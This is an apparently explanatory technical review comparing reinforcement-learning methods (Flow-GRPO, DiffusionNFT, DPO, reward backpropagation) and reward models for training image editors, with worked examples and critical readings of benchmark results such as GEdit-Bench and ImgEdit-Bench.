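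Both images therefore move the prediction from −1.0 to −1.2, although the editor has copied only one of them. An image with r = 0.5 has no effect at first because its two parts cancel out. For any image, the first update is the ordinary fine-tuning update on that image multiplied by β(2r − 1). This multiplier is positive for images that score above the group's average and negative for those below it.

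The mirrored velocity gives each bad image a definite target. With the simpler approach of fine-tuning on the good images and subtracting the loss on the bad ones, an editor could lower its loss without limit by making ever larger errors on the bad images. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough network, the best prediction is v_old + (2/β)·Δ, where Δ points from the average of all the images towards the good ones. A smaller β moves this prediction further from the old one, v_old. They found training stable with β near 1, but also used 0.1 to raise the reward faster.

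When the part of the loss that handles bad images was removed, the rewards collapsed almost immediately. Training only on good answers works well for language models, however. If an editor were asked to make a car red and trained only on its better results, it would learn what the red cars have in common but not what separates them from the blue ones.

The older editor, which generates the images, also has to be updated, so Zheng and colleagues move its weights part of the way towards the new editor's after every round. Copying the new weights completely raised the reward quickly at first but made training unstable, while very small moves made learning slow. So they start with large moves and reduce them later.

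### When every attempt is good

The advantage formula has a weakness that matters more as the editor improves. The table compares the earlier group with one in which all four attempts succeeded. In the last column, Z is 0.224 for both groups.

| Rewards | Advantages | r with the group's own standard deviation | r with the same Z for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0, 0.28, 0.72, 1 | 0, 0.28, 0.72, 1 |
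| 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0, 0.28, 0.72, 1 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 |

The rewards in the second group are 20 times closer together, but dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantages. Training then moves the editor as strongly away from the car with a reward of 0.95 as from the one with 0.2. A difference of 0.03 between two good edits may come only from small fluctuations in the vision-language model's probabilities, in which case the editor would be learning from noise and might abandon a good way of painting cars.

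Li and colleagues illustrate this problem with a request to change a car to red, which their editor usually gets right. They solve it by ignoring any group whose mean reward is above 0.9 and whose standard deviation is below 0.05. The second group in the table has a mean of 0.965 and a standard deviation of 0.011, so it does not affect the update.

The paper calls its measure of spread variance in the text but standard deviation in the heading of the same passage. Standard deviation makes more sense. Rewards between 0 and 1 with a mean above 0.9 can't have a variance above 0.09, so a limit of 0.05 on the variance would remove nearly all successful groups.

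The rule doesn't remove all the noise. Rewards of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 give the same four advantages as the groups in the table, but the rule keeps this group because its mean is low. If all four cars are still blue, the editor learns from reward differences that may mean just as little.

Another solution, shown in the last column of the table, is to use one value of Z for all groups. The second group then gets values of r close to 0.5 and hardly affects the editor. Li and colleagues mention the standard deviation of all rewards as a possible choice for Z, but their explanation of the filter assumes division by each group's own standard deviation. If they used a shared value in practice, the filter had little to correct. This could explain why adding it raised the editor's score on GEdit-Bench by only 0.02 points out of 10, which could easily be due to chance.

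### Which steps deserve the credit?

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage because the reward comes only at the end. But the steps affect different features. Near t = 1, the picture is almost pure noise, and the editor determines large features such as the position and overall color of the car. The last steps add details such as reflections in the paint.

The steps don't influence the update equally. According to a formula in Zheng and colleagues, the sampler determines how strongly each step affects the weights. With the usual choice of σ and steps of equal size, this strength is proportional to √((1 − t)/t). The square root is 3 at t = 0.1 and 0.33 at t = 0.9, so a step near the end counts nine times as much as one near the start. The algorithm therefore concentrates on details, even when the reward depends mainly on whether a car is red.

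TempFlow-GRPO, a 2025 variant, changes these weights. Luo and colleagues describe it as emphasizing the steps with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, which are the early ones. In their experiment with the same editor and reward model, it produced a better GEdit-Bench score than Flow-GRPO. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) also addresses how to divide the reward between steps.

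DiffusionNFT's loss needs a weight for each time t, even though the method has no sequence of steps to weight. Zheng and colleagues found that training was more stable when noisy times, which come early in generation, got more weight, and that it collapsed when they got less. They settled on a weight that adapts to the size of the editor's error. Two different algorithms thus seem to benefit from more weight on the early part of generation. In editing, the source image already fixes most of the layout, so the best weights could differ from those for text-to-image models.

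### Learning from ranked pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of a preferred edit A and a rejected edit B, without a numerical reward. For flow models, the usual version mixes both images with noise and measures the error of the predicted velocity for each. If e is the squared error of the editor in training and e_ref that of a frozen copy of the original editor, the loss is:

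L = −log sigmoid( κ · [ (e_ref(A) − e(A)) − (e_ref(B) − e(B)) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models, with the improvement on each image in place of its score. The loss falls when the editor gets better at predicting the preferred edit or worse at predicting the rejected one. The constant κ controls how strongly the pairs affect the editor. Zheng and colleagues point out that this method relies on approximations, since it uses a flow model's errors in place of the probabilities that DPO requires.

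The loss can also fall when the editor gets worse at producing both edits. This happens, for example, if the error on the preferred edit rises by 0.1 and the error on the rejected edit rises by 0.3. The frozen copy is only a baseline and does not prevent this.

Liu and colleagues compared DPO with Flow-GRPO and two simpler methods on text-to-image generation. All four methods generated the same number of images per group and differed only in how they used the images' scores.

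| Method | How it uses a group |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Learns from every image according to its advantage |
| DPO | Prefers the best image to the worst |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains only on the best image |
| Reward-weighted regression | Trains on all the images and gives higher rewards more weight |

Flow-GRPO did best. DPO came second when the current model generated new images every 40 training steps, but did worse when all the images came from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on the best image also improved over time, but reward-weighted regression, which resembles HIVE's reward-weighted loss, did not. Reward-weighted regression trains the model to copy bad images less strongly, but never moves it away from them.

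Flow-GRPO may lead partly because it uses all 24 images in a group, whereas DPO uses two. The experiment also gave DPO the benefit of freshly scored images, although DPO's main appeal is that it doesn't need them. The comparison covered only text-to-image models.

### Using the judge's own gradients

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT use only the reward model's score. But if the reward model is a neural network whose weights are available, its gradients also show how that score would change if any pixel became slightly redder or darker. Backpropagation can carry these gradients through the editor's steps to adjust the editor's weights directly.

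Zheng and colleagues call this approach reward backpropagation and describe it as highly effective but limited in two ways. The reward has to be differentiable, meaning that the score must change smoothly as the image changes. Backpropagating through the chain of steps also takes a lot of memory and can make gradients grow out of control, so the method usually trains only the last, least noisy steps.

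A vision-language model can meet the first condition because its probabilities change smoothly, even though its written scores do not. NP-Edit trains an editor using gradients from a vision-language model that judges the edits. The editor needs only a few steps to produce an image, so the gradients have few steps to pass back through.

Zheng and colleagues show that Flow-GRPO can be seen as estimating the gradient of the judge's score, which backpropagation computes exactly. Flow-GRPO tries small random changes, observes the rewards, and moves in the direction that did better on average. This estimate is rough because it relies on only a dozen attempts, while an image contains thousands of numbers. But the exact gradient also reflects the judge's mistakes, so with backpropagation the editor may learn tiny changes that raise the score without improving the picture.

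### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs from the judge | What it keeps from generation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | A score for each new edit | Every step of each image | Generating images with a random sampler and processing the steps again |
| DiffusionNFT | A score for each new edit | Only the finished images | Predictions from both the old and the new editor for each example |
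| DPO on a fixed collection | The preferred edit in each pair | Nothing, since the images already exist | Collecting pairs, which go out of date |
| Reward backpropagation | A differentiable score | The whole chain of steps, in memory | Memory for the editor and the judge together |

DiffusionNFT seems to be faster than Flow-GRPO, the other main algorithm. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on four text-to-image rewards, it was 3 to 25 times as fast. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the right objects, colors and positions, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 within about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000.

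These figures come from the team that developed DiffusionNFT, and part of the saving comes from leaving out classifier-free guidance, a common technique in which a model makes one prediction with the text and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them. The same text-to-image model scores 0.63 on GenEval with guidance but only 0.24 without it, so part of DiffusionNFT's rise from 0.24 to 0.98 is improvement that guidance would have provided without any training. DiffusionNFT still finished ahead of Flow-GRPO despite starting lower.

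The choice of sampler probably contributes as well. Zheng and colleagues got worse results when they trained DiffusionNFT on images from a random sampler instead of a deterministic one, especially for a human-preference reward that is sensitive to leftover noise. Flow-GRPO can't avoid this problem because it depends on the random sampler for its probabilities. *Neighbor GRPO* is designed to keep the group comparisons without the random sampler by contrasting deterministic runs.

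There is less evidence for editors. Li and colleagues trained the editor FLUX.1 Kontext with both DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO, and DiffusionNFT scored higher on ImgEdit-Bench. Flow-GRPO still scored lower when they computed the standard deviation differently.

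## Does a better reward model produce a better editor?

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT train an editor to make edits that score highly, so more accurate scores should lead to better edits. Luo and colleagues tested this by training the same editor, OmniGen2, with several rewards. More accurate rewards mostly produced better editors, but one comparison suggests that the spread of the scores matters too.

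### Choosing the best of several edits

Before training an editor, Luo and colleagues ran best-of-N selection, a test that takes less compute. The editor makes N attempts at each request in GEdit-Bench, and EditScore picks the one it scores highest. This measures how well the reward model finds the good edits that the editor already makes.

EditScore tested its reward model by using it to choose among candidate edits from OmniGen2, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit. Averaging four scoring runs consistently led to better choices than a single run. OmniGen2 improved the most, so it was used in the main training experiments. Qwen-Image-Edit improved the least.

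A simple model shows why the gain differs between editors. Suppose the quality of an editor's attempts at one request has a standard deviation of s, and its correlation with the reward model's scores is ρ. If both quality and scores follow normal distributions, choosing the best of N attempts raises the average quality by:

gain = ρ · s · m

Here m is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.42 for eight. With s = 1 point and ρ = 0.6, using the reward model to choose among eight red cars adds 0.85 points. If another editor's attempts vary by only 0.3 points, the same reward model adds 0.26.

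Luo and colleagues attribute the small gain for Qwen-Image-Edit to the training its developers had already given it after supervised fine-tuning. This is plausible because such training can make an editor's attempts better and more alike. But they did not test a version without that training, and any strong editor has less room to improve. In the *UniWorld-V2* experiments, a later version of Qwen-Image-Edit also gained less than half as much on ImgEdit-Bench from policy optimization as FLUX.1 Kontext did.

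### One editor, five rewards

For the main comparison, Luo and colleagues trained OmniGen2 separately with five rewards. The accuracy column repeats how often each reward model agreed with experts about overall quality on EditReward-Bench (BAAI). The other columns describe the editor after training.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy of the reward | Semantic consistency | Visual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit-Bench |
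|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore-7B, four runs | 72.7% | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore based on Qwen3-VL-8B, four runs | – | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 | 3.62 |

The two rewards with low accuracy did little to improve the editor's GEdit-Bench score, while the more accurate ones raised it by 0.4 points or more. EditScore-7B is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so fine-tuning the judge and averaging its scores turned a loss of 0.06 points into a gain of 0.40. GPT-4.1 produced the best result on ImgEdit-Bench and a slightly better one than EditScore-7B on GEdit-Bench, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that EditScore consistently outperforms GPT-4.1 as a reward.

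The paper also describes Qwen2.5-VL-72B as failing to provide meaningful guidance, but it is fairer to call it an unreliable reward. The editor trained with it still gained 0.14 points on GEdit-Bench and 0.20 on ImgEdit-Bench, the latter almost as much as the 0.23 gained with EditScore-7B. Luo and colleagues base their judgment on the training curve, which was unstable with the Qwen model and steadier with EditScore. When the curve is unstable, the result depends heavily on when training stops, which can't be seen from a single figure in a table.

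Luo and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in one of these differences by repeatedly resampling the test results. The editor trained with EditScore-7B led the one trained with Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 0.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.45. If the other comparisons have similar margins of about 0.17 points, the gain from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1's lead over EditScore-7B on GEdit-Bench are both too small to distinguish from zero. The interval accounts only for the choice of test requests, so another training run could produce a larger difference.

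The most direct evidence that accuracy matters comes from comparing training with one EditScore run per image to training with four. Both setups used the same reward model, trained on the same labels, so only the random error in the scores differed. With four runs, the editor improved faster and reached a higher final score.

### Results on unfamiliar requests

Luo and colleagues also tested the editors on EmuEdit, a benchmark they describe as outside the training distribution. It uses older automatic measures. CLIP-I and DINO measure how similar the edited image is to the source, and CLIP-O measures how well the edited image matches a caption of the intended result.

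| Reward used in training | CLIP-I | DINO | CLIP-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.876 | 0.822 | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.871 | 0.814 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.884 | 0.843 | 0.312 |
| EditScore-7B, four runs | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.310 |
| EditScore based on Qwen3-VL-8B, four runs | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.310 |

The editor trained with EditScore-7B stays closer to the source photo, but the CLIP-I and DINO scores don't show that it makes the requested changes any better. An exact copy of the source would get a perfect 1 on both, and the match with the caption hardly changed. The editor's higher semantic consistency on GEdit-Bench makes copying unlikely, since copies get 0 there, but milder edits could explain part of both the higher consistency and the closeness to the source. The CLIP-I scores are therefore weak support for the paper's claim that EditScore beats GPT-4.1 on unfamiliar data.

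### Other editors and training settings

Using EditScore-7B as the reward also improved FLUX.1 Kontext. Its overall score on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.15 to 6.87, its semantic consistency from 6.59 to 7.16, and its visual quality from 7.61 to 7.95.

The choice of algorithm made a large difference. With the same reward, OmniGen2 scored 6.68 after training with Flow-GRPO and 7.21 with TempFlow-GRPO, a variant that gives more weight to the early, noisy steps. This 0.53-point gap is about twice the gap between using Qwen2.5-VL-72B and EditScore-7B as the reward.

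The score also depended on how each training round's images were divided among edits. The 7.21 came from 12 attempts at each of 24 edits. With the same number of images, the score was 7.07 for 8 attempts at each of 36 edits and 6.90 for 16 attempts at each of 18. Luo and colleagues suggest that small groups of attempts make the advantages noisy, while large groups leave too few different requests in each round.

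Generating the training images in fewer steps also lowered the result, from 7.21 with 20 steps to 7.11 with 16 and 6.98 with 12. Text-to-image models had learned just as well from rough images made in 10 steps, so using fewer steps seems to hurt editing more.

### When more accurate labels did not help

Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score the same subset of edits, trained one EditScore-7B reward model on each set of scores, and used each reward model to train OmniGen2.

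| | GPT-4.1 labels | GPT-5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labelling model | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy of the trained reward model | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| Standard deviation of the reward model's scores | 2.868 | 2.533 |
| Editor's GEdit-Bench score, graded by GPT-4.1 | 6.375 | 6.292 |
| Editor's GEdit-Bench score, graded by GPT-5 | 5.834 | 5.768 |

GPT-5 judges edits more accurately than GPT-4.1, but its labels led to a slightly worse editor according to both graders. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels gives a wider spread of scores. Luo and colleagues conclude that this spread can matter more for training than the labelling model's accuracy, and they cite a theory about language models in support.

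### Why the spread of rewards can matter

The theory comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards a model's own outputs receive for one prompt. For an editor, this is how much the scores vary across its attempts at the same red car edit.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a more accurate reward model can still have a lower variance if its scores are close together. Suppose four cars deserve rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One reward model gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which puts every pair in the right order but has a variance of only 0.000125. Another gives them 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. It gets one of the six pairs wrong, but its variance is 0.05, 400 times as large.

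To raise the average reward, training follows the gradient, the direction in the model's weights that increases it fastest. Each output contributes to the gradient in proportion to the difference between its reward and the average. A standard inequality therefore limits the size of the gradient:

‖gradient‖ ≤ √(reward variance) · √(average of ‖∇ log p‖²)

Here p is the probability of an output, and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that makes this output more likely. When all the rewards are almost equal, the gradient is close to zero even if the rewards rank the outputs perfectly. In the example, the limit for the first reward model is one-twentieth of the limit for the second.

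A small gradient could still grow quickly as training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen in language models with low reward variance. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times as long. They also prove, for a simplified kind of model, that a perfectly accurate reward can make learning arbitrarily slow, while a very inaccurate one can make it fast. The inaccurate reward speeds up learning if it gives one good output a much higher score than all the others.

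The best reward also depends on the editor being trained. If the instruction is to paint a car red, a reward that only distinguishes red cars from blue ones helps an editor that often leaves the car blue, but an editor that always paints it red gets the same score every time and learns nothing.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. A larger reward model stood in for human preferences. One of the six ranked every pair of outputs correctly, but the researchers had deliberately made its scores very close together. The model trained with it improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate rewards.

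After one pass over the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with real improvement. Accuracy on the language model's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the experiment included the artificial reward model with squeezed scores. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

However, high variance doesn't make up for inaccuracy. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model produced the largest increase in the scores that model gave, but the language model's real quality did not rise accordingly because the reward was inaccurate. Accuracy also matters more when training runs longer, because with imperfect rewards, real quality stopped improving sooner and could even fall.

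Best-of-N selection depends only on which edit scores highest, so it can't reveal whether a reward model's scores are too close together. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N selection, however little its scores differ.

### How well the editing experiment supports the theory

The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 labels is weak evidence for the theory. The two editors differ by only 0.083 points with one grader and 0.066 with the other, while changing the number of attempts from 12 to 16 made a difference of 0.31. The graders' agreement makes bias towards one editor less likely, but both judged the same two editors, so chance variation in training could still explain the difference.

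Neither editor seems to have learned much. OmniGen2 scored 6.28 without training, so the gains were about 0.10 and 0.01 points if the same grader produced that figure. The theory is about how fast an editor learns, and a short training run could show a difference in that. But gains this small are weak evidence about which reward would eventually produce the better editor.

The experiment also doesn't compare the effects of accuracy and spread, because OmniGen2 learned from reward models that were almost equally accurate, not directly from GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. GPT-5 is 5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.1, but the reward models trained on their labels differ in accuracy by only 0.1 points, or about one of the benchmark's 1,238 pairs. The result does show that a more accurate labelling model doesn't always produce a more accurate reward model.

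That tie may not hold for OmniGen2's own edits. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), which introduces benchmarks for editors and reward models, notes that existing tests often compare outputs from different editors. Policy optimization instead compares several attempts by the same editor. In language-model experiments by Razin and colleagues, one reward model was 76% accurate on other models' outputs but only 59% on outputs from the model being trained.

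The standard deviation in the EditScore comparison is also a looser measure than reward variance. Luo and colleagues report the spread of raw scores but don't specify which edits it covers. If it covers different requests, it may partly reflect differences in their difficulty, which don't help an editor choose between attempts at the same edit.

Flow-GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so doubling all the scores in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Razin and colleagues used RLOO in their main experiments, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a narrow spread of rewards makes its updates smaller.

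In Flow-GRPO, a narrow spread of scores is more likely to do harm by magnifying random errors in them, the problem that the group filter in *UniWorld-V2* addresses. The editor benefits when the gap in scores between good and bad attempts is large relative to the random error. Averaging four EditScore runs fits this explanation, since it improved training even though it should narrow the spread by removing random variation.

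### Training an editor with text-to-image rewards

It may also be possible to train an editor without an editing reward. Many text-to-image reward models already score an image against a caption for qualities such as realism and appeal. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (August 2026) introduces Lever-Edit, a framework that trains editors with these models.

The main obstacle to using a text-to-image reward for editing is that it needs a description of the finished picture, whereas an instruction such as "make the car red" describes a change. Lever-Edit therefore gives the source image and the instruction to a vision-language model, which writes a caption of the intended result, such as "a red car parked outside a shop on a wet street". The caption includes both the change and the main things to preserve.

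The first stage trains only a short series of vectors placed before the vision-language model's input and leaves the model's weights fixed. Two text-to-image reward models, HPSv3 and RealGen, score the captions, and policy optimization makes captions with high scores more likely. A second loss keeps the captions close to examples written by a stronger model such as GPT or Gemini, so they don't drift from the requested edit.

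The paper's formula for the first loss scores each caption with the source photo, in which the car is still blue. Taken literally, this would favor captions that leave out the change, and only the second loss would counteract that preference. The formula may be imprecise, but the paper doesn't clarify whether it is.

In the second stage, the caption writer stays fixed and DiffusionNFT trains FLUX.1 Kontext with the text-to-image rewards. The learned vectors also give the editor more information about the images and the request.

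The table compares Lever-Edit with simpler captions for the same editor. The middle columns show EditScore's scores on Lever-Bench, a set of 1,880 requests that focuses on cases where existing editors fail.

| Caption used in training | HPSv3 | Instruction following | Preservation | GEdit-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.27 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 5.763 |
| The instruction itself | 5.98 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 5.755 |
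| Ordinary vision-language model | 7.32 | 0.625 | 0.924 | 5.706 |
| Stronger proprietary model | 8.26 | 0.719 | 0.925 | 5.517 |
| Lever-Edit | 14.98 | 0.704 | 0.926 | 5.788 |

Lever-Edit almost tripled the HPSv3 score, one of its training rewards, but raised the overall GEdit-Bench score by only 0.025. Compared with careful captions, using the instruction itself as the caption led to better instruction following and nearly the same GEdit-Bench score. Careful captions helped more with preservation, which rose from 0.904 to 0.926.

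Some of the reported improvement comes from the captions used for scoring rather than from better edits. SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, gave the untrained editor 0.0769 with the original instructions and 0.0784 with Lever-Edit's captions. The trained editor scored 0.0788 with the same captions. Changing the captions accounts for about four fifths of the total increase. The same effect may have raised the HPSv3 score.

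The caption is Lever-Edit's main protection for the source image, because the text-to-image rewards never compare the edited image with it. The paper acknowledges that text can't fully describe a person's identity or preserve an image pixel by pixel. If the caption mentions a shop but not its sign, an editor can garble the sign's lettering and still match the caption. Similarly, a caption that describes a red car would also match a different red car of the same type.

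The paper describes its results as competitive with training on editing rewards, but its main comparison doesn't include an editor trained that way. Luo and colleagues used EditScore to raise FLUX.1 Kontext's GEdit-Bench score by 0.72 points, though they used a different algorithm and their editor scored higher before training. On EditReward-Bench (BAAI), HPSv3 with Lever-Edit's captions was about 9 percentage points more accurate than EditScore at judging instruction following, but this did not lead to a comparable gain on GEdit-Bench.

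## How large are the gains, and do people see them?

On the two main benchmarks, policy optimization has usually raised weaker editors' scores by several tenths of a point and strong editors' scores by much less. Vision-language models give these scores, so a higher score doesn't prove that people would prefer the new edits. The few human studies of trained editors also found improvements, but most leave out basic facts such as the number of comparisons.

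### Which edits improved with Edit-R1

*UniWorld-V2* tests its Edit-R1 framework on FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev], Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 and the UniWorld team's own editor, also named UniWorld-V2. The team trained all three on its 27,572 image-instruction pairs at only 512 by 512 pixels, using 24 A100 GPUs for Kontext, 48 for Qwen and 72 for UniWorld-V2.

GPT-4.1 graded the edits on ImgEdit-Bench from 1 to 5. "Adjust" covers changes to an object's attributes, such as making a car red, and "hybrid" requests combine several edits.

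| Task | Kontext before | Kontext after | Change | Qwen before | Qwen after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 4.12 | 4.19 | +0.07 | 4.32 | 4.34 | +0.02 |
| Adjust | 3.80 | 4.20 | +0.40 | 4.36 | 4.40 | +0.04 |
| Extract | 2.04 | 2.43 | +0.39 | 4.04 | 4.37 | +0.33 |
| Replace | 4.22 | 4.32 | +0.10 | 4.64 | 4.62 | −0.02 |
| Remove | 3.09 | 3.91 | +0.82 | 4.52 | 4.65 | +0.13 |
| Background | 3.97 | 4.08 | +0.11 | 4.37 | 4.31 | −0.06 |
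| Style | 4.51 | 4.68 | +0.17 | 4.84 | 4.89 | +0.05 |
| Hybrid | 3.35 | 3.72 | +0.37 | 3.39 | 3.90 | +0.51 |
| Action | 4.25 | 4.63 | +0.38 | 4.71 | 4.80 | +0.09 |
| Overall | 3.71 | 4.02 | +0.31 | 4.35 | 4.48 | +0.13 |

Object removal accounts for almost 30% of Kontext's gain. For Qwen, more than three quarters of the gain came from hybrid and extraction requests, while the other seven tasks improved by an average of only 0.04 points. The benchmark has about 80 cases per task. If scores within a task have a standard deviation of 1 point, the task's average has a standard error of 0.11, so the slight drops for replacement and backgrounds could easily be due to chance.

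Qwen already scored above 4.3 on seven of the nine tasks, so it had little room to improve on most of them. Its largest gain was on hybrid requests, where it had been weakest. But the original Qwen-Image-Edit had scored 3.82 on those requests, so the training mostly made up for the newer release's drop in score.

The amount of training data doesn't explain which tasks improved. Extraction rose by at least 0.33 points for both editors, although the team used only 600 extraction samples. The training also covered replacement and background changes, but these improved little or not at all.

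ImgEdit-Bench is also close to the training data, because the team used object annotations from the ImgEdit project to prepare many of the training requests. The team treats GEdit-Bench, which is scored out of 10, as the test of unfamiliar requests.

| Editor | Semantic consistency | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev] | 6.52 → 7.28 | 7.38 → 7.49 | 6.00 → 6.74 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 8.15 → 8.36 | 7.86 → 7.87 | 7.54 → 7.76 |
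| UniWorld-V2, after training | 8.39 | 8.02 | 7.83 |

Almost all of the improvement is in semantic consistency, so we can't tell from it whether the editors now follow instructions more often or make fewer unwanted changes to the rest of the image. The trained Kontext also outperformed FLUX.1 Kontext [Pro], the stronger official version, which scored 6.56 on GEdit-Bench and 4.00 on ImgEdit-Bench.

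UniWorld-V2 has the best results, with 7.83 on GEdit-Bench and 4.49 on ImgEdit-Bench. The paper gives no score for this editor before reinforcement learning, so its gain can't be calculated. Its lead over the trained Qwen editor is only 0.07 points on GEdit-Bench and 0.01 on ImgEdit-Bench.

### HP-Edit: a reward tuned to human scores

*HP-Edit* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human scores to improve the prompts for a vision-language model instead of training a reward model. An existing editor attempted 50 to 100 requests for each of eight tasks, and people rated the results from 0 to 5. A 3 meant the edit generally followed the instruction but looked poor, and a 5 meant it met every requirement and looked realistic. The researchers then wrote a scoring prompt for each task and added questions until the vision-language model's scores closely matched the human ones. They named the result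 HP-Scorer.

The prompt for color changes includes checks for whether the new color has spread to neighboring parts, text or the background, whether reflections look natural, and whether surfaces look like flat paint. A flat red patch over a car should therefore lose marks. But the prompts for adding and removing objects don't include a check for whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. These are among the edits for which vision-language models are worst at judging preservation.

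Li, Wang and colleagues assembled RealPref-50K, a training set of 55,795 requests based on real photographs of common objects. A vision-language model wrote the instructions, and editors including Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 attempted them. The researchers discarded cases where the attempt scored 5, because an editor learns little from requests it already handles perfectly.

They trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with Flow-GRPO, but kept its original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights (a technique known as LoRA). A formula turned each HP-Scorer score s into a reward:

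r = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 2s))

Scores from 0 to 5 become rewards of about 0.01, 0.05, 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99, so improving an edit from 2 to 3 adds 11 times as much reward as improving it from 4 to 5. If one group of red car edits includes scores of 2, 4 and 5, the last two get nearly equal rewards, and training mainly teaches the model to avoid edits like the first. If all the edits in the group score 4 or 5, Flow-GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales the small difference between their rewards back up.

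Li, Wang and colleagues tested the editor on RealPref-Bench, their own set of 1,638 requests. GPT-4o gave the scores using the HP-Scorer prompts.

| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an object | 4.81 | 4.91 | +0.10 |
| Removing an object | 4.85 | 4.93 | +0.08 |
| Replacing an object | 4.78 | 4.78 | 0.00 |
| Replacing the background | 4.54 | 4.73 | +0.19 |
| Changing a color | 4.36 | 4.75 | +0.39 |
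| Blurring the background | 4.17 | 4.55 | +0.38 |
| Changing the lighting | 3.54 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Changing the style | 4.73 | 4.78 | +0.04 |
| Overall | 4.47 | 4.67 | +0.20 |

The paper states in one place that the trained editor ranks first on all eight tasks, but the original Qwen-Image-Edit scored higher on style, at 4.88. The largest gains are in color, blur and lighting, where a result can follow the instruction and still look wrong.

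Choosing harder requests contributed more than improving the scoring prompts. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained on unfiltered requests with a basic scoring prompt, the editor's score fell from 4.47 to 4.39. Training on the harder, filtered requests instead raised it to 4.58, and adding task-specific scoring prompts raised it to 4.67. On a smaller set of requests, direct preference optimization reached 4.52 and Flow-GRPO reached 4.59, which fits the earlier text-to-image results that favored training on fresh attempts.

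HP-Edit's largest reported gain is its least reliable. On the English requests in GEdit-Bench, the overall score rose from 7.54 to 8.30, more than three times the gain Edit-R1 achieved with the same editor. But all three of HP-Edit's English scores are identical to its Chinese scores, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables. The original editor's English scores also match those in *UniWorld-V2* exactly, so the before and after scores may come from different grading runs. On the Chinese requests, the overall score rose by 0.18, from 8.12 to 8.30.

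### Scores from different papers don't match

Untrained FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev] scores 6.00 on GEdit-Bench in *UniWorld-V2*, 6.15 in *EditScore* and 5.77 in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*. These differences are as large as many of the gains from training. Step1X-Edit's scores vary even more, from 5.90 to 6.97, though the papers may have tested different versions.

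A fair measure of improvement must therefore compare scores from before and after training in the same paper, with the same model grading both. By this measure, Kontext gained 0.74 points with the UniWorld team's Edit-R1, 0.72 with EditScore and 0.47 with Guo and colleagues' verifier. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen-Image-Edit, but it gained only 0.05 points, from 7.45 to 7.50.

Qwen improved only slightly overall, but its scores on some types of edit changed more, in both directions. Its semantic consistency score rose from 4.01 to 4.62 on requests to change a movement or pose, but fell from 9.00 to 8.69 on requests to change text. Kontext, which was weaker to begin with, improved by 1.40 points on movement and 1.30 on text.

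### When the same judge teaches and grades

GPT-4.1 scored the edits that EditScore learned from, and it is also a common grader on GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench. An editor trained with EditScore therefore learns to satisfy a model that imitates its future examiner. To see how this can inflate a gain, suppose that the judge's score S is the sum of the quality people would see, Q, and a consistent bias, B. The measured gain is then:

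change in S = change in Q + change in B

Suppose the judge gives an extra half point to pictures with very saturated colors, and the reward model has learned the same bias from the judge's labels. Training then makes the editor produce oversaturated pictures more often. If their share rises from 20% to 80%, the average score rises by 0.3 points (0.5 × 0.6), even if people see no improvement. Random scoring errors matter less because they mostly average out over hundreds of requests.

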